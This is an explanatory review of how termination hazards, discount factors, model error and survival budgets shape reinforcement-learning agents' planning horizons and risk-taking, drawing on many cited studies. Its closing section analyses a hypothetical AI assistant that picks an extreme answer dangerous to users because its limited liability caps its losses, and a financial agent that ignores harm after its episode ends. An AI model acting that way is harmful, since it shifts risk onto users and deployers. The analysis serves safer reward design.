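| 0.9405 | None | 0.9405 | 2.9 |

Only the first agent switches to the delayed reward once it has learned that the world is safe. Until then, it probably still takes the reward of 4 because its value estimates reflect the old hazard, so its behavior would carry over without a change in its values.

Researchers who study people and animals have the same difficulty. *The anatomy of choice*, a paper on a theory of decision-making as inference, warns that fitting a discount parameter to observed choices cannot reveal which beliefs about the future produced them. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* treats the believed chance of receiving a delayed reward separately from dislike of waiting. An artificial agent's designer can read γ in the training code. But a network trained to predict returns learns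 values that already combine γ with the risk of termination, so inspecting those values alone doesn't separate the two.

An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can also infer the wrong rewards, even from a perfect record of an agent's behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. A proof in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a choice between two branches, where one adds an extra reward now and the other adds a larger one later. For the agents in the table, adding 1 point to the immediate reward and 3.4 points to the one in 20 steps doesn't change any choices, because they value the two additions equally. An agent with an effective discount factor of 0.99 would value the delayed addition at 2.8 points and might choose differently.

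### When the agent can lower the hazard

This section has so far assumed that the agent's actions can't affect its survival. If they can, a dangerous environment may give it a reason to plan ahead. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, with a γ of 0.99 and a hazard of 5%. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9405), or 16.8 points. Suppose it can also build a shelter that cuts the hazard to 1%, but building takes ten steps, during which it earns nothing and the hazard stays at 5%. Once the shelter is built, the expected return is 50.3 points. Discounted for the ten steps and the chance of not surviving them, that is 27.2 points at the start, so the agent should build. It would be giving up a sure reward for a distant benefit, in an environment that most people would call harsh.

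The conclusion reverses if most of the danger is unavoidable. With a separate 20% hazard that the shelter does not reduce, carrying on without a shelter is worth 4.0 points and building one is worth 0.3, because the agent will probably not live to use it. A high unavoidable hazard therefore gives an agent less reason to reduce the hazards it can avoid.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a controllable risk of termination to teach agents to stay within limits. They replace the fixed s with a continuation probability α that depends on the state and the action, so the discount factor becomes γα and varies from step to step. Exceeding a limit, such as the maximum force on a joint, lowers α, which shrinks the current reward and all later ones. The termination exists only in the calculation, and in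 one of their two methods the simulated body keeps moving after it. They used this approach to teach a simulated human figure with 90 muscles to walk while staying within its limits. The gait was as realistic as one trained with an established method, and it reached its most realistic form after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the established method.

Learning is also harder when survival depends on the policy. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that the size of a correct learning update depends on the expected length of an episode, which changes as the policy improves. Most standard formulas assume the length is fixed or infinite. In most of the paper's experiments, agents learned faster with formulas that accounted for the random length.

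### When the hazard is unknown

A designer may also vary the hazard between episodes without telling the agent. This can make waiting the better choice even though the average hazard stays the same, as in the earlier corridor example, where the hazard was either 2% or 22%. The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou derived the general result in 1998, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) applied it to reinforcement learning.

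It is easiest to write the hazard as a rate λ, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt). For small values, λ is almost the same as the probability of termination per step. Suppose each episode draws its own λ from an exponential distribution with mean k, in which low hazards are common and high ones rare. The density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The chance of surviving t steps is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

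S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ

The two exponentials combine into one, and the integral runs from 0 to infinity:

S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This curve is called *hyperbolic discounting*, and it describes the choices of people, pigeons and rats better than exponential discounting does. It falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Here is how the curve for an uncertain hazard with a mean of 0.05 compares with the curve for a known hazard of 0.05.

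| Steps until the reward | Weight with a known hazard | Weight with an uncertain hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Uncertainty about the hazard gives every delayed reward more weight, by a factor of about 25 at 100 steps. An agent collects a distant reward only if the episode lasts that long, and the episodes that do are mostly those that drew a low hazard. The size of the effect depends on the distribution, but any spread in λ around the same mean raises the chance of survival at every delay. The popular claim that unpredictable conditions make organisms short-sighted is therefore wrong for this kind of unpredictability. In practice, an environment with a more uncertain hazard may also have a higher average hazard, which has the opposite effect.

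Surviving is also evidence that the hazard is low. After t steps, the expected hazard falls from k to k/(1 + kt), so an agent that initially estimated it at 0.05 should estimate it at 0.025 after 20 steps. Suppose the agent can have 6 points at step 20 or 12 points at step 50. At the start, these options are worth 3.0 and 3.4, so it plans to wait for the 12. If it survives to step 20 and updates its estimate, the 12 points are worth 6.9 and it still waits. An agent that instead restarts the original discount curve at every step values the 12 points at 4.8 and takes the 6.

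In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue against using Sozou's model to explain why people abandon patient plans at the last moment, because people who had survived or waited that long should have become more patient. They propose that such reversals come from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. An agent that learns about the hazard as it goes should keep to its plans, but one with a hyperbolic discount curve written into its objective may not.

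Hyperbolic choices create another identification problem because someone with exponential preferences and some distrust of a promised payoff can look like someone with hyperbolic preferences. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that when people doubt the payoff will come, their effective discount rate can decline with the length of the wait.

An agent that learns only from its own survival can also become too confident that it is safe. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and could not run on a real computer. If it compares a world with a 5% chance of death at each step to an otherwise identical safe world, each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.95. After 100 steps, those odds are 0.6% of their starting value. They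 can't rise again, because the only evidence against the safe world would be the agent's death. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of the risk on the path it follows goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. The agent can still believe that actions it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, are deadly.

Ordinary training avoids this problem because the network also learns from episodes that end in termination. However, an agent that starts learning only after deployment, in a single long run, is closer to AIXI's situation.

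### The Pathworld experiment

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a small environment called Pathworld. The agent's only decision is which path to follow. The first path is 1 step long and earns 1 point, the second is 4 steps long and earns 2, the third is 9 steps long and earns 3, and so on. Each episode had a hidden hazard drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, and an agent that died on the way got nothing.

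The agents trained in a version of Pathworld without this hazard, using a hyperbolic discount function that Fedus and colleagues had chosen. The researchers then compared the agents' value estimates with the true values under hazard. To discount hyperbolically, an agent learned values for many exponential discount factors at once and took a weighted average of those values.

When the hyperbolic agent's discount curve matched the true hazard distribution, its mean squared error was 0.002, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for agents with a single exponential discount factor. Wrong assumptions about the hazard reduced or eliminated this advantage. Assuming twice the true mean hazard gave an error of 0.493, and assuming half of it gave 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's 0.566. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266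 for an exponential agent with a γ of 0.975.

The exponential agent with that γ also chose the best path under the original hazard, but it misjudged the values of the other paths. A tenth path, 100 steps long with 10 points at the end, would be worth 1.7 points, but the agent, with its γ of 0.975, would value it at 0.8. That error would lead to a bad choice only if the better paths were closed.

Pathworld therefore confirms the mathematics and shows that discounting can prepare an agent for dangers it has never encountered. It isn't evidence that exposure to an uncertain hazard makes agents discount hyperbolically, because the researchers built the discounting into the agent. The equivalence implies that an undiscounted agent trained under the hazard would learn the same values if it learned accurately, but the experiment didn't test this.

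Fedus and colleagues also tried the method on Atari video games, where the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 games. But an agent that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one of them did nearly as well. The improvement came from the extra learning task, so the Atari results provide little evidence about hyperbolic discounting itself.

### Low rewards and the incentive to end an episode

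Frequent termination and low reward are both "harsh", but they affect the best policy in different ways. Scaling all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but adding or subtracting a constant is sure to do so only if all episodes have the same length. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, adding c to the reward at every step changes the return of a policy to

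G + c × N

where N is the expected number of steps under that policy, with later steps discounted. A positive c pays the agent for staying alive, and a negative c pays it for ending the episode.

Suppose an agent with a γ of 0.99 can either reach a prize of 10 points in 20 steps or step into a pit that ends the episode at once. Without other rewards, the prize is worth 8.2 points after discounting and the pit 0, so the agent walks to the prize. If the agent also loses 1 point per step, the discounted penalties on the way to the prize add up to 18.2 points, which brings the total to −10.0. Stepping into the pit loses only 1 point, so the agent should choose the pit unless the prize is above about 21 points.

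This agent's γ is unchanged, it is neutral towards risk, and it knows exactly what will happen. It still looks reckless and short-sighted to an observer, because it gives up a large prize and walks into the most dangerous square on the map. In such a world, a hazard would even raise the agent's expected return. Receiving −1 point per step is worth −100 points if the agent exists forever, but −16.8 if it faces a 5% hazard at each step.

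Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. Death yields no further reward, so its value is zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent avoids actions that mean certain death as long as some alternative has positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, making them negative, the agent takes a deadly action whenever one is available. Martin and colleagues suggest that this could serve as a safeguard, since a system built to prefer death would shut itself down once it was capable enough, but they concede that such a system would itself be dangerous.

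Experiments have shown both effects in *imitation learning*, where an algorithm infers rewards from demonstrations and trains an agent on them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared versions of one such algorithm in several gridworlds. Agents whose rewards were always positive kept going until the time limit and failed every task. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well where finishing the task was the only way to end the episode. In a gridworld with several ways to end it, they finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could have either sign. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests, includes one with only three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other,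 so an algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes does well in one version and badly in the other.

A researcher who compares agents from "rich" and "poor" environments therefore has to check whether rewards are above or below zero. Cutting rewards from 1 to 0.1 per step doesn't change the best policy, but cutting them to −0.1 can make an early end the best outcome available. If the agent must live off a survival budget, a stock of resources whose exhaustion ends the episode, low rewards also raise the risk of early termination.

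## How unreliable outcomes change the best planning horizon

Early termination shortens an agent's horizon because it takes away future rewards. Noise doesn't change the average reward, so an agent that is neutral towards risk and knows the averages should plan equally far ahead in a noisy world and a steady one. But most agents have to estimate the averages from limited experience, and errors in those estimates can mean that an agent earns more by planning less far ahead.

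In the earlier choice between 4 points now and 10 points in 20 steps, an agent with a γ of 0.99 should wait. If the later prize is 0 or 20 points with equal chance, its expected value is still 10 points, so the agent should still wait. The penalty that Tannira and Bettencourt apply to fluctuating rewards is also zero for a risk-neutral individual. Unreliable actions can matter more, because a robot that sometimes slips reaches its goal less often, which lowers the goal's average value. But an agent that knows how often it slips can include this in its forecasts and doesn't need to lower γ as well.

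Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that with an exact model of the environment, the only reason to plan with a lower discount factor is to save computation. In battery scheduling with perfect information about the future, for example, profit rises with the length of the planning window and then levels off (*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, 2026). Planning further ahead wastes computing time but doesn't reduce profit.

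### Planning with an inaccurate model

Some agents learn a model of their environment, for example by counting what followed each action, and then search the model for the best plan. Errors that hardly matter for a single step compound over a long plan. Suppose every step of a 20-step route succeeds with probability 0.90, but the agent's few trials suggest 0.95. The agent then expects to complete the route 36% of the time, when the true figure is 12%. The search makes this worse because the plans that look best are often the ones the model overrates. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting.

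Noise makes each observation less informative. The error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so if the standard deviation of outcomes doubles, the agent needs four times as many observations for the same accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues separate two discount factors. The designer judges the agent by γ_eval, while the agent plans with a γ that may be lower. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss (the value lost compared with the best policy) is at most

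R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2n)

R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state. Π is the number of policies that would be best under at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks with more data but grows quickly with γ, since 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 for a γ of 0.9 and 10,000 for a γ of 0.99. Π also grows with γ. At a γ of 0, the only policy that can be best is to take the largest immediate reward in every state. With ten states, two actions and a γ close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, so a bad policy is more likely to look good by accident.

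The formula gives the right direction for the effect but overestimates how much data an agent needs to benefit from planning ahead. When Arumugam and colleagues applied it to a set of random environments, the best γ was 0 below about 50,000 observations, and the full horizon was best only above 900,000. Jiang and colleagues found that planning ahead helped with far less data in experiments on similar environments. They generated 1,000 environments with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. The best γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of two or three steps, and rose with the amount of data. The best horizon was this short even though the plans were scored with a γ_eval of 0.99, at which rewards 100 steps away still matter.

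Jiang and colleagues found the best γ by comparing results in the true environment, which a real agent can't do. But they also tried choosing γ by cross-validation, making plans with one part of the data and testing them on another. This came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data. A designer who tunes γ this way on scarce data will therefore tend to produce a short-sighted agent without intending to. The experiments varied the amount of data, not the noise, so we can only infer, though fairly safely, that noisy outcomes also shorten the best horizon.

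A planner can also compensate for a bad model without shortening its horizon. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 and had the planner assume that some of its future actions would be random. The benefit was almost the same as that of a shorter horizon, and more randomness was again better when data were scarce.

### Discounting as regularisation

Many agents learn the values of states directly, without a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a lower γ has a second meaning for them. After moving from state s to state s′ and receiving reward r, such an agent changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error

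r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ) V(s)

The first three terms are the error for an agent that uses the full γ_eval and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls every estimate towards zero, with a stronger pull on larger estimates. If the learning rate is multiplied by γ/γ_eval to compensate for the multiplication, the two agents learn the same values. Statisticians call this kind of pull regularisation, and use it to stop chance results in a small sample from producing extreme estimates. With a γ_eval of 0.99, lowering γ to 0.9 adds a pull of 0.1 × V(s), and lowering it to 0.5 adds 0.98 × V(s).

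A lower γ can therefore help an agent for reasons unrelated to time. In small gridworlds, Amit and colleagues found that lowering γ made value estimates more accurate when data were scarce, but an ordinary penalty on large parameters worked about as well. Lowering γ helped most when the data covered all states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. In simulated robots trained for 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less training, lower values generally did better, though the results varied a lot between robots.

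The finding about even coverage matters for dangerous environments because, if episodes often end early, most of the data come from states near the start. A lower γ then has little regularizing effect on states the agent rarely visits, so it may help least with the states the agent knows least about. Amit and colleagues did not test such environments.

### Poor sight and accumulated experience

An agent may also be unable to see which state it is in. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random environments with ten states, then merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one groups. The agent could see only which group it was in and had no memory. For each version they computed the γ above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as the number of groups fell. If all states look the same, the agent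 can't adapt its actions to where it is, so a γ of 0 is enough.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart while adding random errors to the sensor readings. With accurate sensors, the highest γ they tried, 0.98, earned the most reward. With errors of standard deviation 0.1, shorter horizons could do better, and with errors of 1 no agent learned the task. This is the most direct test of noise discussed so far, because they varied the noise themselves. However, they added it only to the agent's sensor readings, not to its rewards.

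A short horizon may be harmful if the agent can reduce its uncertainty by looking again. Shortening the horizon because the agent is uncertain may then prevent it from learning more. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that places extra value on information with one that counts only reward. In two tasks where the agent needs several observations to tell what situation it faces, the planners behaved identically at a γ of 0.9, because the benefit of more observations was too far in the future. At 0.99, the planner that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other.

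Experience from earlier tasks lengthens the best horizon if the tasks are similar. In *POMRL* (2022), Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues gave a planner 15 related tasks in sequence, with only five observations of each action in each state per task. The planner used the average of its earlier models as a starting guess for each new model. The best γ was below 0.5 after the first few tasks and above 0.7 by the end. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed at about 0.5. Variation between tasks keeps the best horizon short because what an agent learns in one task helps little with the next.

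In later work on larger learned models, too, planning further ahead isn't always better. *HaM-World* (2026), which tests a learned model for controlling simulated bodies, describes a trade-off between looking further ahead and accumulating error. Controllers of this kind make a new plan after every real observation, so they use predictions only about 3 to 12 steps ahead. Similarly, every language-model agent tested in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) became less accurate as the number of future actions it had to predict rose from one to three.

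But better prediction may not be enough to make long plans work. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of one learned model, and the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst at long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much recent history they received, so the cause is unclear.

An agent can also adjust its own horizon. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an agent learns how large its model's errors are around each state, then plans further ahead where they are small. It learned more efficiently than a standard model-based method and a model-free one. Shorter planning emerges from training here, but only because the designer built in a rule that links the planning horizon to model error.

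### When impatience corrects a wrong expectation

Burk and Averbeck (2023), in *Environmental uncertainty and the advantage of impulsive choice strategies*, tested whether impulsive agents do better in uncertain environments. They compared two simulated agents in three tasks. The patient agent had a γ of 0.99 in every task, and the impulsive agent had a γ of 0.6 in the first, 0.55 in the second and 0.65 in the third. Both agents had the same fixed expectation of how certain the environment was, and Burk and Averbeck made the actual environment more or less certain than that.

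In the first task, the agents chose between a small reward now and a larger one later, which they could lose at any step of the delay. As with termination, an agent's choice depends on the product of γ and the chance it expects of keeping the later reward through each step. Burk and Averbeck scored the agents on the undiscounted reward they collected, so the correct weight per step is the true chance of keeping the reward.

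| Environment | Expected chance per step | True chance per step | Patient agent's weight | Impulsive agent's weight | Earned more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less certain than expected | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.59 | Impulsive |
| More certain than expected | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.33 | Patient |

In both cases, the agent whose weight was closer to the true chance earned more. In the less certain environment, the patient agent chose the delayed reward every time and usually lost it. The impulsive agent did better because its low γ happened to cancel most of its excessive optimism. In the more certain environment, even the patient agent chose the delayed reward only about 30% of the time, because it expected to lose that reward. An agent that formed its expectations in an unreliable environment and then moved to a reliable one would make the same mistake.

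The second task was to guess which of two colours was more common in an urn. Agents lost 0.1 points for each bead they drew, gained 10 for a correct guess and lost 12 for a wrong one. Both agents expected the more common colour to make up 55% of the beads. When it made up 75%, the patient agent scored higher because it drew more beads and guessed more accurately. The impulsive agent scored higher at 54%, where extra draws lost points and revealed little, but its advantage was much smaller (an effect size of 0.59, compared with 2.93 for the patient agent's).

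In the third task, the agents repeatedly chose between three options with unknown chances of paying out. From time to time, a new option replaced one of them. Trying a new option is an investment in information that is useful only while the option lasts. Both agents expected a replacement on 8% of trials, and they earned the same when that was the true rate. The patient agent earned more when the true rate was below 6%, and the impulsive agent, which tried new options less often, earned more when the rate was above 14%.

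Burk and Averbeck therefore attribute the benefit of a lower γ mainly to the mismatch between the agent's expectations and its environment. They note that an agent with accurate expectations would earn the most with a γ of 1. So an agent that learned the true risks would lose the reason for a low γ. They also note that lowering an agent's expectations would have helped it in the same way as lowering its γ. As with termination, an observer who sees only choices can't easily tell which of the two has changed.

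Burk and Averbeck set the discount factors by hand, so their study shows that impatience can be an advantage but doesn't show that training produces it. A low discount factor might emerge if an outer process, such as evolution or a designer's search over settings, selected among agents that persistently overestimated future rewards, but they did not simulate such a process.

### Discounting that adapts to uncertainty

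People may plan less far ahead when they are uncertain. Harhen and Bornstein (2022) tested this in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning*, using a game in which players mine planets for gems. The first dig on a planet yields about 100 gems. Each further dig yields on average 80% of the previous one on rich planets, 50% on neutral planets and 20% on poor ones. Players can leave for a fresh planet at any time, but the journey takes much longer than a dig. The next planet has an 80% chance of being the same type as the last. A player who knew all this should leave once another dig would yield less than the game's average for the same amount of time. People and many other animals tend to stay longer, which biologists call overharvesting.

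In Harhen and Bornstein's model, players sort planets into types as they gain experience. H measures their uncertainty about the type of the current planet; it is zero if they are sure and highest if all types seem equally likely. They compare the expected yield of another dig with the value of leaving, which is the average yield for the same amount of time multiplied by

γ_eff = 1 / (1 + e^(−b + cH))

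The constants b and c differ between people. If b is 2 and c is 1, γ_eff is 0.88 when H is 0 and 0.73 when H is 1, so uncertainty makes leaving less attractive and the player stays longer. Harhen and Bornstein justify this by arguing that planning with an unreliable model calls for a shorter horizon. But γ_eff multiplies the value of leaving only once, however long the delay, so it is discounting in a looser sense than γ is.

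The behaviour of 116 players mostly fitted the model. They overharvested on poor and neutral planets but not on rich ones, and did so less as the game went on. After arriving at a planet of a different type, when they should have been least certain, they overharvested more on poor and neutral planets. Across all planets, this effect was not quite significant. The model predicted 64% of players better than two simpler learning models did. But neither simpler model learned planet types, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of adaptive discounting from that of learning the types.

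Unpredictability early in life might make this response stronger. Harhen and Bornstein (2023) simulated learners with unpredictable early experience and found lower motivation and a bias towards learning from bad events, even when the total reward was the same. *Early-life unpredictability modulates planning horizon in a structured foraging task* (Chen, Harhen and colleagues, 2024) then tested 297 adults on the planet game, 263 of whom also completed a questionnaire about childhood unpredictability.

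People who reported more unpredictability had a slightly higher c, meaning that their discounting increased more with uncertainty (rank correlation 0.084, p = 0.048). Reported unpredictability was unrelated to b, so these people were not more impatient in general. This suggests that they would plan as far ahead as anyone else when they understand their surroundings, which differs from the usual reading of life-history theory.

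The evidence is weak, though. The overall correlation would not be statistically significant after correcting for tests of all three of the model's parameters. Two of the questionnaire's five subscales, on unpredictability in the parental and physical environment, had stronger correlations of about 0.15 and 0.16, but the other three showed no correlation. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found no effect of childhood unpredictability in a standard foraging task. Their own participants were about 47 years old on average, so many were recalling events from decades before.

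## How survival budgets make agents avoid or seek gambles

A survival budget gives an agent that maximises expected reward a reason to avoid or seek gambles, because losses drain the budget and the episode ends when it runs out. Hazard and noise change how far ahead the agent should plan, but they don't give it such a reason. A loss of 10 points lowers the agent's total reward by more than 10 if it ends an episode that would have brought in many more points. It lowers the total by less than 10 if the agent has only 3 points left and the other 7 are never deducted. Behavioural ecologists worked out an early version of this argument for small birds in winter.

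### The energy budget rule

A small bird can't feed at night, so it needs enough energy at dusk to last until morning. Suppose it can choose between a steady food source and a variable one with the same average. If its energy at dusk follows a normal distribution, its chance of surviving the night is

P = 1 − Φ((R − μ) / σ)

where R is the energy it needs, μ the energy it expects to have, σ the spread around that expectation, and Φ the cumulative normal probability. When μ is above R, a smaller spread raises the chance of survival. When μ is below R, a larger spread raises it, because only unusual luck will save the bird. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, trace this rule to a 1981 paper by Stephens and call it the energy budget rule.

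The rule followed a 1980 experiment by Caraco and colleagues, described in *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*. They gave yellow-eyed juncos a choice between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the fixed feeder, while birds short of energy preferred the variable one.

Later experiments have been much less consistent. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. In a 2025 experiment, *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food patches when travel between patches was short. When longer travel made the environment poorer, they became indifferent but did not come to prefer the variable patches.

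Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, revised the rule to account for how much the choice matters. The following example illustrates their argument with a bird that needs 100 units of energy at dusk and a variable source with a spread of 20.

| Expected energy at dusk | Survival with steady food | Survival with variable food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0% | 0.6% |
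| 80 | 0% | 16% |
| 95 | 0% | 40% |
| 105 | 100% | 60% |
| 120 | 100% | 84% |
| 150 | 100% | 99.4% |

Close to the threshold, the wrong choice lowers the bird's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. At 50 or 150 units it barely changes that chance, so natural selection hardly favors the better choice and the bird may show any preference. This "gradual" rule is compatible with many of the negative results. It is also harder to refute, since experimenters rarely know how far from starvation an animal expects to be.

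Low reserves don't always favour gambling either. A bird that could starve before dusk may have to play safe early in the day, even if it is on course to fall short by evening. A bird that must survive many nights also has reason to be cautious, because it should avoid starting the next day with very little. A well-fed bird, by contrast, may do best to gamble if a lucky day would let it breed. Houston and Rosenström therefore reject the general claim that animals should take risks whenever they are in need.

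### Limited liability against survival

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) gives the slot-machine player from earlier sections a budget and makes it stop as soon as the budget reaches zero. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, generalise this problem and work out what an ideal agent would do. Their agent's budget b changes from one round to the next according to

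b_t = b_{t−1} + max(−b_{t−1}, R_t)

where R_t is the reward in round t. An agent with 10 points that suffers a loss of 100 ends up with 0, not −90. The reward it experiences is therefore max(−b, R), the original reward clipped at the remaining budget. The value of having budget b at time t is then

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) × v_{t+1}(b′)

where the sum covers all the positive budgets b′ the agent might have next. The first term reflects limited liability, meaning that the agent does not bear losses beyond the point at which its episode ends. It favours gambles, because the worst outcomes look milder than they are. The second term is the value of surviving, and it favours caution, because an agent whose budget reaches zero gets none of the later rewards.

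One of their test problems shows how the two terms compete. A silver coin always pays 1. A gold coin wins or loses 10 with equal chance, so its average is 0. Suppose the agent has a budget b below 10, and let F be the value of all later rounds if it survives. For simplicity, assume that F is the same whichever coin the agent picks now. Silver is worth 1 + F. Gold is worth 5 − b/2 + F/2, since the agent wins 10 half the time and otherwise loses only b along with its future. Gold is the better choice if

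F < 8 − b

In the last round F is 0, so an agent with fewer than 8 points should choose gold, even though it is a fair coin flip with an average gain of zero. When many rounds remain, F is large and the agent should choose silver. An exact calculation that also lets the agent gamble later gives a similar answer. With a budget of 1, gold is at least as good as silver in games of up to eight rounds and worse in longer games.

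Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove three general results:

- With a large enough budget, the agent is risk-neutral and chooses whatever has the highest average reward. It is always enough to be able to absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round, so the required budget shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds to come, the agent tends to choose the action that is most likely to keep it going, even at a considerable cost in reward.
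- With a small budget near the end, it chooses the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is.

The paper states at one point that large budgets encourage risk aversion, but its first result shows that they make agents risk-neutral. Agents become cautious when they have a small budget and a lot of future to lose.

Anything that reduces the value of future rewards therefore pushes an agent with a small budget towards gambling, including a risk of termination unrelated to the budget. Suppose the coin game has no fixed end but stops with some probability after each round, and the agent keeps what it has earned. With a hazard of 5%, the later rounds are worth about 19 points and silver is best at every budget. With a hazard of 20%, they are worth about 4 points and gold is best for any budget below 4. A low discount factor has the same effect. This is the closest match so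 far to the popular life-history prediction, because a dangerous environment makes the agent both short-sighted and willing to gamble, but only if the agent is also close to ruin and has limited liability.

The same reasoning doesn't apply directly to birds. Houston and Rosenström note that if a bird only has to avoid starvation, a danger from predators or disease that is the same for every foraging option doesn't change its best choice, because the danger lowers each option's chance of survival in the same proportion. Such danger can favour gambling if the bird also benefits from reaching a higher level of reserves, for example by getting a chance to breed before it dies.

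### An assistant that prefers the extreme answer

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate their theory with an AI assistant whose budget is a total of points for user satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The user ends the conversation if the total falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one.

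| Action | Possible rewards | Average | Average with a budget of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant would lose only 10 points in either bad outcome. The extreme answer then has the highest average, 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so the assistant chooses it. In a final round, the extreme answer has the highest average for any budget below 50. At a budget of 50, its average falls to 7 points, the same as the moderate answer's.

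With a budget of 20 or less, either bad outcome ends the conversation, and the extreme answer is half as likely as the other answer to produce one. The extreme answer is therefore safer for the assistant, even though it is more dangerous for the user. When the conversation is long, asking for more detail becomes attractive at low budgets because it never drives the user away. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the assistant stopped choosing the extreme answer when the horizon rose from 100 to 200 rounds.

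Punishing the disaster more heavily has no further effect once the penalty exceeds the assistant's budget. If the designer changes the −100 to −1,000, the true average of the extreme answer drops to −40.5, but the assistant can still lose only 10 points, so the answer is still worth 9 to it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer should instead reward an alternative whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the harmful action. In the final round, raising the reward for a neutral user from 1 to more than 9 would make the assistant ask for more detail.

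They say that if the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, the designer could not rule out the disaster at low budgets. This is slightly too strong, because paying the assistant 1 point for a dissatisfied user would raise the moderate answer's average to 9.1. But few designers would want to reward dissatisfaction.

The argument also depends on how the training code counts losses. If the code gives the agent the full −100 on its final step, a larger penalty deters it in the usual way, and only the survival term still distorts its choices. The agent still has limited liability for harm that occurs after the episode, because it never experiences that harm. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of a financial agent whose rewards stop when a company goes bankrupt, while the people who deployed it still have to deal with the debts.

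A second conflict arises if the agent plans less far ahead than its owner would like. With less future to protect, the agent may gamble where its owner would prefer caution. Shortening an agent's planning horizon can improve its plans when its model is inaccurate, but it could also make the agent gamble more when its budget is low.

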